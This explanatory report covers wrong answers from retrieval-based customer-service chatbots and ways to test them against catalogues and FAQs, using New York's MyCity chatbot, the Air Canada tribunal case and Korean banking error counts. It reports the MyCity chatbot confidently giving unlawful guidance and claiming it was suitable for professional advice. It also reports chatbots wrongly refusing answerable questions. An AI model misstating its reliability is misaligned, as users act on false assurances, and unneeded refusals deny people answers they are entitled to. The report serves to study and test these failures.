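# Wrong answers from retrieval-based customer-service agents, and how to find them by checking against product catalogues and FAQs

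## How a customer-service agent finds its answers, and what makes one wrong

Many companies and public bodies now use software to answer questions that customers once put to a help desk. The customers may be consumers, or businesses that order in bulk and budget around the price they are given. The software is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write plausible text by training on large amounts of it. A model alone has no access to a seller's current prices or a customer's open orders, so developers connect it to the organisation's web pages, lists of frequently asked questions (FAQs), and product and account databases. The system first searches these sources, then writes an answer from what it finds. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, and a system that uses it is a retrieval-grounded agent.

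Retrieval leaves an agent less room to invent answers, but it introduces other errors. The search may miss the right page or return an outdated one, and a database may return the exact price of the wrong product. An organisation can look for such errors before release by asking the agent questions and comparing its replies with trusted records. For example, suppose a seller's catalogue lists a label printer at 189 euros, but a web page that nobody has updated since the last price rise lists it at 169 euros. A business customer asks the agent what the printer costs.

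### Catalogue rows and FAQ entries

A product catalogue is the seller's table of products. Each row is a structured record of one item, with exact values in named fields such as price, stock and specifications. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce*, the documentation for merchants who send their catalogues to ChatGPT, shows how detailed these records can be. Every version of a product that a customer can buy separately, such as a colour or size, has its own identifier. Separate fields hold the active sale price and the price before any discount, and the availability field takes values such as "in stock", "backorder" or "discontinued". A program can compare any of these values with the one given in an answer.

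An FAQ entry is a question together with its approved answer, which the company has written in ordinary prose. Google's *FAQ (FAQPage, Question, Answer) structured data*, a specification for marking up such pages, requires one answer per question and stores it as free text. Google Cloud's *Data store tools* classifies FAQs as structured data, presumably because question and answer sit in separate columns, but a checker still has to treat the answer as prose. For example, one answer in Google's FAQ specification includes a response time of 7 to 10 days, which is as definite as a price but has no field of its own, so a checker has to find it inside a sentence.

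### Searching passages

Suppose the agent looks for the printer's price on the seller's web pages. The developers have already split those pages into passages, and an embedding model has turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The same model turns the customer's question into a vector q. The system then ranks each passage vector d by its cosine similarity to the question, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is closer to 1 when the two vectors point in more similar directions. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline built to resemble those in industrial use, in which a second model reorders the best candidates and only the top few reach the language model that writes the answer. Many systems also run a keyword search,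 which catches exact words such as a model name.

Newer agents search several times. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (Bako, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Airbnb that advises support staff rather than customers. For each case, the agent runs three to five searches over summary pages, follows their links to the underlying articles, drafts its guidance and copies up to fifteen supporting excerpts. A script then rejects any excerpt that does not appear word for word in the article it cites. This rules out invented quotations but does not detect out-of-date articles.

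In all these arrangements, similarity depends much more on topic than on the specific values stated. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave thirteen embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the number (a 20% stake, a 5% stake). On average, the models placed the right answer nearer to the question only slightly more often than chance. Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, compared pairs of statements about the same fact. Pairs that contradicted each other had a mean cosine similarity of 0.812, compared with 0.800 for pairs that restated each other, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. Yadav sells a rival storage method and the dataset had only 98 pairs, but the mechanism is plausible. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented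 Generation* (2026) describes the same mechanism for a policy that changes from 30 days to 60.

So "the label printer costs 169 euros" and "the label printer costs 189 euros" are almost equally similar to the customer's question. The ranking doesn't favour the current price unless the passages have a date or status that the search can filter on.

### Querying a database

The agent could instead query the catalogue directly, in a language such as SQL. For example, it could run `SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = 'LP-200'`, and the database would return 189.00. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) explains how much this differs from passage search. The answer to a question about a company's return policy is already written in a document, whereas the answer to "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" is a count that the database produces only when the query runs.

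To get that count, the agent has to work out which data the question concerns, match "Acme Corp" to a single customer identifier and confirm that the person asking may see that customer's orders. It must then choose the tables and filters, run the query and put the result into words. Ahmed lists the typical mistakes. A query may refer to a column that does not exist, which a check against the list of real columns can catch. Other mistakes are harder to notice, such as using a billing number where the table uses a service number, or joining two tables on fields that share a name but mean different things. A missing condition can silently drop part of the data and leave a remainder that looks plausible.

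The label printer can present the same problem. If the seller stocks a USB version and a network version, "the label printer" matches two rows, and the agent may return the exact price of the wrong one. It may also return the price before discount instead of the current one. If the customer has negotiated terms, the correct price is in an account record that other customers must not see. Ahmed recommends that an agent stop and ask when a name matches several records, and that permission checks run outside the language model so that a badly worded prompt cannot weaken them.

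Ahmed also ran a small experiment with 21 questions, four user roles and two synthetic data sources. One agent turned each question straight into a query. The other first checked permissions, the customer's identity and whether the available data could answer the question. Both started from the same interpretation of each question. When both answered, they were right equally often; the second agent's advantage came from the requests it declined. The experiment is too small to show much about live systems, but it is a good reason to include test questions that the agent should not answer.

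### Choosing a source and writing the answer

Many agents use both a database and documents. The customer-support system in *ShopEase* (2026), for instance, takes customer details from an SQL database and policy text from a passage search. Such a system needs a way to choose a source for each question. *Learning to Route* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit scoring rules. A request for a number adds three points to the database's score, and a question containing "how" or "why" adds three to the documents' score. The paper found that numerical and factual questions usually do better with a database and descriptive ones with documents. Google Cloud likewise advises against using its text-based data stores for questions that need a database lookup.

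An agent that consults every source can still give wrong answers. When Bai and colleagues supplied passages and database results together, the model failed many questions that it had answered correctly from one source, apparently because the extra material distracted it. But some questions need both. Ahmed gives the example of a customer who asks about the service commitment for a current order, which requires the terms from a document and the order's status from a database.

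Routing alone may determine the agent's answer about the printer. The answer to "How much does it cost?" is a number, so the rules of Bai and colleagues would favour the catalogue, which lists the price as 189 euros. An agent that searches web pages for every question may never search the catalogue.

The system puts what it has found into the prompt, the text that the language model receives as input. Bai and colleagues write this step as a = LLM(q, D, F), where a is the answer, q the question, D the retrieved passages and F the facts from the database, turned into text. The model bases its answer on the prompt and, unavoidably, on what it learned in training. Bai and colleagues therefore instruct it not to modify or reinterpret database facts, but a model can still fail to follow that instruction. Retrieved text can also introduce errors. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that, for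 questions about software, an outdated document can overturn an answer that the model would otherwise have got right.

### Faithful and correct

If the agent replies that the label printer costs 169 euros and has a 24-month guarantee, the reply contains two claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check by itself. Scoring each claim separately means that a wrong price still counts as an error when the guarantee period is correct.

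A claim is faithful if the text or data that the agent retrieved supports it, whether or not that material is true. A claim is correct if it agrees with the facts. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using "factual" for correct, and point out that a claim can have either property without the other. Testers cannot check a claim against the facts directly, so they choose a record to stand in for them, called the ground truth. Here it is the catalogue row, which we assume for now is right.

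| What the agent retrieved | Price in the answer | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue row: 189 euros | 189 euros | Yes | Yes |
| Outdated web page: 169 euros | 169 euros | Yes | No |
| Outdated web page: 169 euros | 189 euros | No | Yes |
| Catalogue row: 189 euros | 179 euros | No | No |

An agent could retrieve a price of 169 and still answer with the current price, 189, perhaps because the model's training text included it, or perhaps by chance.

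Some checks compare the answer only with the retrieved text. If that text is the outdated page, such a check passes an answer of 169 euros because the page gives the same price, and it rejects 189 euros, the price the customer will pay. If the search returned both the web page and the catalogue row, the check may pass either price, because each appears in the retrieved text.

The word "hallucination" does not make this difference clear. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that is not in the source but may be true. Some researchers count any statement the retrieved text does not support as a hallucination. Fadeeva and colleagues object that a true statement should not count as one merely because the search failed to find it. In the example of the outdated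 page, 189 euros is a hallucination under the first definition and 169 euros is not, while under the second the reverse is true. Error counts can be compared only if they use the same definition.

For a seller deciding whether to release an agent, correctness seems more important than faithfulness, because customers act on the price they are given. Faithfulness is still worth recording because it helps locate the fault. If the agent faithfully repeated a wrong price, someone should check the web page or the search. If it retrieved the right row but wrote 179, the fault is in how it wrote the answer. A correct price that the retrieved text doesn't support is also a warning, as the model may get the next product wrong. The taxonomy of Leung and colleagues has sixteen types of error, from badly cut passages to faulty arithmetic, but it deliberately leaves out faults in the source material, so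 a developer who relied on it alone would have no category for the 169-euro web page.

### What a checker has to report

A claim can be checked against the ground truth only if both are about the same thing. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checked machine-written memos against company filings. It reported a contradiction only after confirming that the company, reporting period, units and accounting basis matched. Similarly, if a customer-service agent quotes 224.91 euros and the catalogue lists 189, the difference may be only value-added tax at 19 per cent. Google's *How to fix*, a help page for merchants whose submitted prices differ from their web pages, lists other innocent causes: updates that arrive at different times, currency conversion, and minimum order quantities, where the price has to cover the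 smallest number of items a customer can buy. Luo and colleagues also note that their labels show agreement with the chosen documents, not absolute truth. Likewise, OpenAI asks merchants for a complete catalogue export "treated as the source of truth", which determines which record to use when records disagree, but that record can still contain mistakes.

When a claim and a record refer to the same item, date and unit, the claim is supported if their values match and contradicted if they differ. How much difference to tolerate depends on the field. The instructions to the checking model in *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) allow 4.8 to count as 5, which is reasonable for a loose summary of results but wrong for a price.

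The record will neither support nor contradict many claims. For example, the agent may add that the printer accepts recycled label rolls when the catalogue has no field for that. Under the same instructions, missing data must lead to "not enough info" and never to a refutation, and Luo and colleagues also keep unresolved claims out of their error count. Agents themselves sometimes treat missing data as a negative answer. Leung and colleagues give the example of a system that had text about a company's year but nothing about fundraising in December, and replied that the company had raised no funds. A printer agent makes the same mistake if it finds no entry for Bluetooth and tells the customer that the printer lacks it. Testers should count these unresolved claims separately, because some will be false and testers will need a person or another source to find out which.

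An answer can also fail even when every claim in it is supported. If the seller delivers the printer only in packs of five, "189 euros each" is true but will mislead someone who wants only one. Leung and colleagues call an answer incomplete when it is correct and comes from the source material but misses critical details. A claim-by-claim check cannot detect such an omission, so the tester has to write down beforehand what a sufficient answer must contain.

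The remaining outcome is abstention, where the agent declines to answer or says that the information is not available. Abstention is right only when the record has no answer. In another case from Leung and colleagues, a system received a customer-style question about which platform a travel company had introduced. It replied that the platform was "not specified" because it had cut the document just after the sentence that named an online booking platform. The label for a wrong refusal depends on its wording. If the record lists a price, "I could not find the price" is an unnecessary refusal, but "the seller does not publish a price" is a false claim about the record, which Luo and colleagues count as contradicted. A check against the retrieved text alone would pass the "not specified" reply, just as it passes 169 euros for the printer, because the retrieved text did not include the sentence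 naming the platform.

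## Two public failures: New York's MyCity chatbot and Air Canada

New York City's chatbot for business owners and Air Canada's website chatbot both gave wrong answers about publicly available rules. Detailed accounts of the errors come from journalists and city auditors in the first case and a British Columbia tribunal in the second. These accounts make it possible to compare the answers with the rules and consider whether testing before release would have caught the errors.

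### What New York promised

The city announced its chatbot on 16 October 2023 as part of MyCity, its new website for municipal services, though its auditors later dated the launch to September. In a press release, the NYC Mayor's Office (2023) promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Microsoft supplied the technology through its partnership with OpenAI. At the launch event, Mayor Eric Adams said the danger of AI lay in letting people search the entire internet, with all its misinformation (NYC Mayor's Office, *Transcript*, 2023). He said the city's chatbot would draw only on information the city knew to be accurate, so people would get the right answers.

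Limiting the chatbot's sources keeps out mistakes from elsewhere, but it can still give wrong answers if the search or the model fails, or if the pages don't contain the relevant rule. A spokesperson for the city's small-business department was more careful and told The Riverdale Press that the chatbot would answer business questions "so long as it has that information present".

Kevin Kim, who headed that department, demonstrated the chatbot at the launch by asking how to start a restaurant in New York. The reply listed the steps and the licences. An audience can easily see that such a reply is detailed, but checking whether it is right would take several hours.

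### The answers beside the rules

Reporters later asked the MyCity chatbot narrower questions, many of which had a yes-or-no legal answer. The nonprofit newsroom The Markup published the results on 29 March 2024 in *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*. Four of the wrong answers concerned everyday decisions for an employer, landlord or restaurant owner.

| Subject | What the chatbot answered | The rule |
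|---|---|---|
| Tips | An employer may take a cut of workers' tips | Employers may not take any part of a tip, though they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage |
| Schedule changes | No regulations cover informing staff | City law requires fast-food and retail employers to give advance notice of schedules |
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept tenants on rental assistance | Landlords may not refuse tenants because of a lawful source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives |
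| Cash | A restaurant may refuse cash | A 2020 city law requires businesses to accept it |

Quartz compared the chatbot's answers on tips and vouchers with official guidance. The tips rule comes from the state's Department of Labor, and the city's website describes the voucher rule, which dates from 2008. The Markup called the answer on schedules wrong but didn't cite the relevant rule, the city's Fair Workweek Law. That law covers only certain industries, so "there are no regulations" is false, but telling every employer to give advance notice would overstate the law.

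Rosalind Black, the housing director of a legal-aid organisation, also found errors when she tested the chatbot after hearing from The Markup. It told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and that there were no limits on residential rents. Landlords cannot lock out anyone who has lived in a home for 30 days, and many of the city's flats are rent-stabilised. Days after the story appeared, the chatbot was still giving the Associated Press false guidance. In *New York City’s AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*, Offenhartz (2024) reported answers suggesting that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it told customers.

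The reporters showed that the chatbot got several basic rules wrong five months after launch, and that it stated the wrong rules with no sign of doubt. Their findings can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they picked questions on which a wrong answer would matter and didn't report how many answers were right.

### Asking the same question again

The chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question. At one point it told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten staff members then asked the same question separately, it told all ten that landlords did not have to. Quartz got a correct answer about rental assistance, but much the same wrong answer about tips as The Markup.

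A tenants' lawyer asked the chatbot whether tenants can withhold rent when a landlord fails to make repairs, and it answered with a flat no. THE CITY, a local newsroom that worked with The Markup, then asked the question twice more in identical words and got replies that differed drastically from the first. One of them included a new statement that the chatbot was "not a lawyer", so New York City may have been changing the system in the meantime, and the variation may not all have been due to chance.

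A tester who asks each question once can easily miss an error of this kind. If an agent answers a question wrongly with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance that n attempts all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.3, a tester who asks once misses the error 70 per cent of the time, while one who asks ten times misses it about 3 per cent of the time. The voucher question got ten wrong answers out of ten, which suggests that p was high for that question, at least while The Markup was testing.

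The problem persisted after the version that the reporters tested. For the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked whether a restaurant could put its trash five feet from its property line. The chatbot replied that it had no information and that its knowledge was limited to city government topics. When they asked again, it gave a detailed answer. It also gave no useful reply about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but a detailed one for a "5 year old kid". Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. Testers therefore need to ask each question several times and in several wordings, including those used by people who are not fluent in English.

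### The city's defence and the audit

The city kept the chatbot online. A spokesperson described it as a pilot that had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers". Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" and argued that letting users find the problems was a normal part of developing technology. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called that approach "reckless and irresponsible". Her objection seems right, because a business owner who acts on a wrong answer may break the law without learning of the mistake, and so may never report it.

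The city also changed its disclaimers. At first it described the chatbot as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information", with a small note that it might occasionally produce "incorrect, harmful or biased content". The city suggested checking answers against the links provided, but many answers had no links. After the reporting, the city labelled the chatbot a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. THE CITY reported that when The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes.

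In September 2024 the city's chief technology officer, Matthew Fraser, answered questions at a council hearing (citymeetings.nyc, *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot*, 2024). Council member Jennifer Gutiérrez said that some people had still been getting inaccurate information about permits the week before, and asked how the city was improving the chatbot. Fraser replied that it had started on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had since moved to GPT-4. He said, without giving figures, that staff had also reviewed every time users asked the questions in the news reports, and had found very few errors beyond the reported ones.

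According to the audit, published in December 2025, the city told the auditors that the chatbot was more than 95 per cent accurate every week and produced almost no hallucinations. The auditors objected to the denominator the city had used. When they divided by the number of questions users had asked, accuracy for August 2025 fell to between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent. The city's calculation also left out responses its staff had labelled "Room for Improvement".

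The city defined a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, including one based on content from outside its business and 311 information pages. A chatbot can do well on that measure even if it wrongly declines to answer questions. In one set of 48 questions that the MyCity chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23.

User ratings are harder to interpret. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 people gave a thumbs up or down, and 50 of those ratings (71 per cent) were negative. That share is not an error rate, because dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. The city instead divided the negative ratings by all responses, which gave about 2.25 per cent, but this counts everyone who left no rating as satisfied.

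Mayor Zohran Mamdani succeeded Adams in January 2026 and decided that month to remove the chatbot. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that a member of the transition team had seen the earlier coverage and suggested that cutting the chatbot could save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its maintenance cost was unclear. The $100 million in the audit is for the whole MyCity programme. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February.

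### Air Canada's bereavement fare

In March 2024, Kim told a panel that an error like Air Canada's "can't happen to government". That error had reached British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes what happened.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page headed "Bereavement travel", which ruled out requests made after travel was complete.

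Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on the website, and it relied on the terms of its tariff without supplying a copy. In the decision, the tribunal member wrote that the airline's position amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Press accounts often present this description as the airline's own argument.

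The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it negligently, and that relying on it was reasonable and caused a loss. The duty required Air Canada to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, and the tribunal found that it had not done so. The airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

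Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars. The tribunal calculated that the two flights would have cost 979.48 dollars at the bereavement rate, including taxes and charges, and awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars in damages. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

The conversation predates ChatGPT's release and today's language-model agents, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The decision is therefore not evidence of how often such agents make mistakes, or of what kind. Its legal reasoning does not depend on the technology, because the tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. But the tribunal did not say how much testing would have counted as reasonable care.

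### Later rulings and a car dealer's offer

Courts have since ruled differently in cases with different facts. On 9 June 2026 the Munich Regional Court held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026) recounts in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources made that connection. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this, much as the Canadian tribunal had rejected the argument about the linked page. Google said it planned to appeal, according to Texas Guardian's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*.

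A Chinese chatbot provider won a case that Cai describes in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*. The chatbot gave a student wrong information about a university campus and promised 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not bind the provider. It also found that the provider was not at fault, given its warnings and its safeguards against hallucination, and that the student had shown no actual harm. Both this court and the Canadian tribunal considered whether the company had been careful, so records of testing before release might help a company's defence in either country.

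Another dispute, in 2026, never reached a judgment. Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car, and "Quinn", which turned out to be a chatbot, offered him 27,162.79 dollars by text message, exactly what he still owed on his loan. He asked for 28,500 dollars, and Quinn called the amount reasonable and proposed an appointment. A salesperson then withdrew the offer and said the dealer's real price was 20,000 dollars. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, the dealer agreed to honour the original offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

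The Air Canada decision concerned misleading information, so it doesn't settle whether a chatbot's offer forms a contract. Jalopnik took the decision to mean that Canadian law was on the customer's side. The UCDA, a dealers' association, thought no enforceable contract existed and noted that Giacomelli had made a counteroffer instead of accepting.

The dealer's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the purchase price. The dealer now lets only human staff present buy-back offers. If the manager's account is right, the number was exact but belonged to a different field, and a check that only searched the customer's record for 27,162.79 would have passed it.

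### Two test items

A test item for either main case needs a question, the record that determines the answer, a sufficient answer, and an answer the agent must not give.

| | MyCity | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do I have to accept tenants on rental assistance? | Can I claim a bereavement fare after I have travelled? |
| Governing record | The city's rule on lawful source of income, with its exceptions | The "Bereavement travel" page |
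| Forbidden answer | Landlords in general may refuse such tenants | A customer may claim the fare after completing the trip |
| Sufficient answer | Yes, apart from the exception for some small buildings | No, the request must come before travel is complete |

The MyCity item would very probably have caught the error, because all ten Markup staff got the forbidden answer. The city may have run tests like this. Its technology office told the auditors that it already tested the chatbot for flaws, but the record it gave them of its 2023 testing was a one-page summary, too brief to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate or inconsistent answers.

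Checking the chatbot's answers against its own sources might have missed the error. The city has not published what the search retrieved for these questions, so the cause is unknown. The voucher rule may have been on a city page outside the 2,000 business pages, the search may have missed it, or the model may have received the rule and misstated it. One clue is that the chatbot's answer about tips cited the city's information on payroll and tip reporting. Judging by its title, that material explains how to report tips and may not mention who can keep them. If so, a comparison with the retrieved text would have shown that the claim was unsupported, but a checker would have needed the state's rule to see that it was false.

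The older model may have been part of the problem, as Fraser's testimony suggested. But the auditors still got inconsistent answers in 2025, after the upgrade, so a newer model was not enough to make the chatbot reliable.

The Air Canada item would also have exposed the error if the tester used the linked page as the ground truth. But Moffatt asked about bereavement fares in general, and the reply was useful apart from the wrong claim. A tester should therefore ask the general question too and check every claim in the answer.

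The chatbot's answer contradicted the page, but we don't know why. Air Canada's representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, which would fit a stored reply written by an employee. If that guess is right, the airline had approved two texts with different rules, and a test that used the stored reply as its ground truth would have marked the wrong answer correct. A tester would have had to ask the airline which text was its policy before writing the test item.

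## Which errors occur in practice: counts from a Korean financial service

The accounts of MyCity and Air Canada explain individual wrong answers, but a company preparing its own tests also needs to know which errors are common. Few companies publish such counts. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper about detecting hallucinations, gives them for a Korean financial chatbot in an appendix. Some of the authors work at KakaoBank, an online bank, but the paper doesn't name the company that runs the chatbot.

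### From 960 flagged answers to a rate of 21.9 per cent

In an internal field test, human assessors read 2,265 answers that the chatbot had written from retrieved documents and flagged 960 (42.4 per cent) as errors. These included hallucinations, poor handling of attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that needed trimming, and outdated reference documents. Finance experts examined 434 of the flagged answers more closely and confirmed 224 of those (51.6 per cent) as hallucinations.

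Cho and colleagues apply that percentage to all the flagged answers:

estimated rate = (960 / 2,265) × (224 / 434) = 0.424 × 0.516 = 0.219

The 21.9 per cent estimate assumes that the 434 answers resemble the 526 flagged answers that nobody examined closely, and that the 1,305 unflagged answers contain no hallucinations. If the 434 were a random sample, the margin of error would give a range of roughly 20 to 23 per cent. But the paper does not say how the team chose them. If the experts started with the answers that looked most like hallucinations, the estimate is too high.

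The confirmed cases are 9.9 per cent of the total (224 of 2,265). This is the minimum rate, provided the experts judged those cases correctly. If all 526 unexamined answers were hallucinations too, the rate would be 33.1 per cent. Any hallucinations that the assessors overlooked would increase it further. For example, if 2 per cent of the unflagged answers contained one, the increase would be about one percentage point.

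The estimate also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Cho and colleagues include answers that depart from the retrieved documents or the earlier conversation, miss the question, or wrongly refuse to answer. If we count only answers that make unsupported or contradicted statements, 192 of the 224 remain and the estimate falls to 18.8 per cent.

On the other hand, the hallucination count apparently leaves out answers that accurately repeated an outdated document, since the paper lists those as a separate kind of error. The share of answers that would have misinformed a customer could therefore be higher or lower than 21.9 per cent. The figure also describes one service at one time, and LinkedIn has reported much lower rates.

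### What the 224 answers got wrong

The raw cases involve private conversations, so Cho and colleagues published only totals. The examples below illustrate their definitions.

| Type | Cases | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 82 | 36.6% | The answer adds an exception that is not in the document |
| Answer without evidence | 65 | 29.0% | The chatbot quotes a cancellation fee, but none of the retrieved passages gives one |
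| Contradiction | 45 | 20.1% | The document concerns a credit loan, the answer a mortgage loan |
| Irrelevant answer | 21 | 9.4% | The customer asks how to apply and learns when to apply |
| Wrong refusal | 11 | 4.9% | The chatbot declines to answer although a passage contains the answer |

The contradictions include 22 wrong numbers, 11 mix-ups of financial terms and 11 conflicts with something said earlier in the conversation. Only one changed or dropped a qualifier such as "only" or "minimum". Of the unsupported additions, 73 were invented details and nine were opinions. Among the irrelevant answers, ten ignored a condition in the question, such as the period or customer group. Eight addressed another aspect of the subject, and three were based on a misreading of the question, such as taking "from" to mean "until".

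Wrong numbers are the easiest errors for a program to find, but they make up only a tenth of the total. In about two thirds of the cases (147), the chatbot added something that the retrieved documents did not support, or answered when they contained no answer.

Some of those 147 answers may have been true, because the definition of hallucination used by Cho and colleagues can include correct answers. To create artificial examples of the second type, they take a correct answer and replace the passages behind it with similar ones that lack the evidence. The answer is still correct but now counts as a hallucination. Only a check against the company's own records could tell such answers from false ones.

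The mix of errors can change greatly with the set-up. Cho and colleagues also had two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each answer 404 benchmark questions. A third model judged 282 of the 808 answers to be hallucinations. Wrong refusals made up 67 per cent of these, compared with 5 per cent in the live service, and GPT-4o produced 186 of the 189. Gemini instead tended to answer without evidence, which accounted for 44 of its 68 errors.

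Only 35 of the 808 answers were irrelevant or contained an unsupported addition or a contradiction. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied the right passage for every question that had an answer, while the live service had to find it. A company therefore can't assume that its agent will make errors in the proportions found in the Korean data.

### How well other models detect them

The benchmark tests whether a language model can recognise such errors in answers it is given. GPT-4o played both customer and assistant in conversations about documents from Korea's financial supervisor and its consumer agency. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then inserted errors, mostly by changing a few words or swapping the passages, and human reviewers corrected the results. This produced 404 faithful and 404 hallucinated answers. The model being tested must judge each answer using only the conversation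 and ten passages.

| Detecting model | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.8% | 88.4% |

The last column is derived from the published accuracy figures. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, catches the most hallucinations only because it flags nearly everything. All these models date from 2024 or 2025 and have more capable successors, so the scores are better evidence of which errors are hard to detect than of what a current model could achieve.

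Half the benchmark's answers are hallucinated, which makes a detector's warnings look more reliable than they would be in service. Suppose a company uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to check 1,000 answers, of which 219 are hallucinations, as in the Korean estimate. At the benchmark's rates, it would catch 184 of them and wrongly flag 87 of the 781 faithful answers, so about a third of its warnings would be false alarms. If the true hallucination rate were 9.9 per cent, more than half of the warnings would be false alarms. Real errors may also be easier or harder to detect than those inserted into the benchmark.

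Irrelevant answers were hard to detect when they came from Gemini. GPT-5 caught 82 per cent of GPT-4o's irrelevant answers but only 41 per cent of Gemini's. GPT-4o tended to stray from the topic, which is easy to see. Gemini tended to give a neighbouring fact from the same document, and the passages can support every word of such an answer. For example, asked when the monitoring of preparations for a new fund-valuation rule would begin, Gemini gave the date the rule took effect.

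GPT-5 recognised 90 per cent of the wrong refusals but only 35 per cent of the justified ones, apparently because it treated any refusal as a fault. A company that used such a judge to choose between two agents might pick the one that guesses when it should refuse.

Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to tell apart faithful answers, hallucinations, wrong refusals and justified refusals. They used 2,624 examples, each with a short explanation that began with whether the passages contained an answer. Training raised the model's accuracy from 68.8 to 89.6 per cent, compared with 85.5 per cent for GPT-5. When trained without the explanations, the model reached 82.2 per cent. But much the same procedure generated the training and test errors, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the procedure.

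### Sorting errors by stage, by cause and by what the reader sees

Cho and colleagues classify an error by comparing the answer with the evidence. Leung and colleagues at Layer 6 AI in Toronto instead classify it by the stage where it began. Of their sixteen error types, three concern splitting documents into passages, three searching, two reordering the results and eight writing the answer. If several stages failed, they assign the error to the earliest one.

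Leung and colleagues labelled 377 wrong answers from their test system by hand. They traced 161 to the search, 77 to splitting documents into passages, 46 to reordering the retrieved passages and 93 to writing the answer. About three quarters of the errors therefore arose before the model began to write. One system missed the reason for typhoons in the Philippines because the relevant passage referred to the Philippines only as "the country", and the sentence that named it was in another passage.

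An automatic classifier then sorted a larger set of 832 wrong answers and put only 34 of them (4 per cent) under fabricated content. In the Korean service, invented details alone made up a third of the hallucinations. The two figures are hard to compare because, when a search fails and the model invents an answer, Leung and colleagues attribute the error to the search, whereas Cho and colleagues record it as an answer without evidence. The classifier is also unreliable, as it agreed with the human labels on the stage of the error in 57.8 per cent of cases and on the exact type in 40.3 per cent.

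Even so, the classification was good enough to guide repairs. Leung and colleagues stopped splitting text in the middle of sentences and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of about 3,100. Errors from the first three stages fell from 560 to 246, while writing errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Without the classification, a developer might have spent the time on the prompt or a better language model instead.

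ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses a scheme designed for customer service. Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *OlaMind*, describe it, and a later version of the paper has four types:

- Misuse of retrieved results means that the search found relevant material, but the agent ignored it, used the wrong part or made something up.
- A factual hallucination contradicts the facts of the business, for example through an invented menu, a wrong deadline or outdated information.
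- A relevance hallucination answers a question that the customer did not ask.
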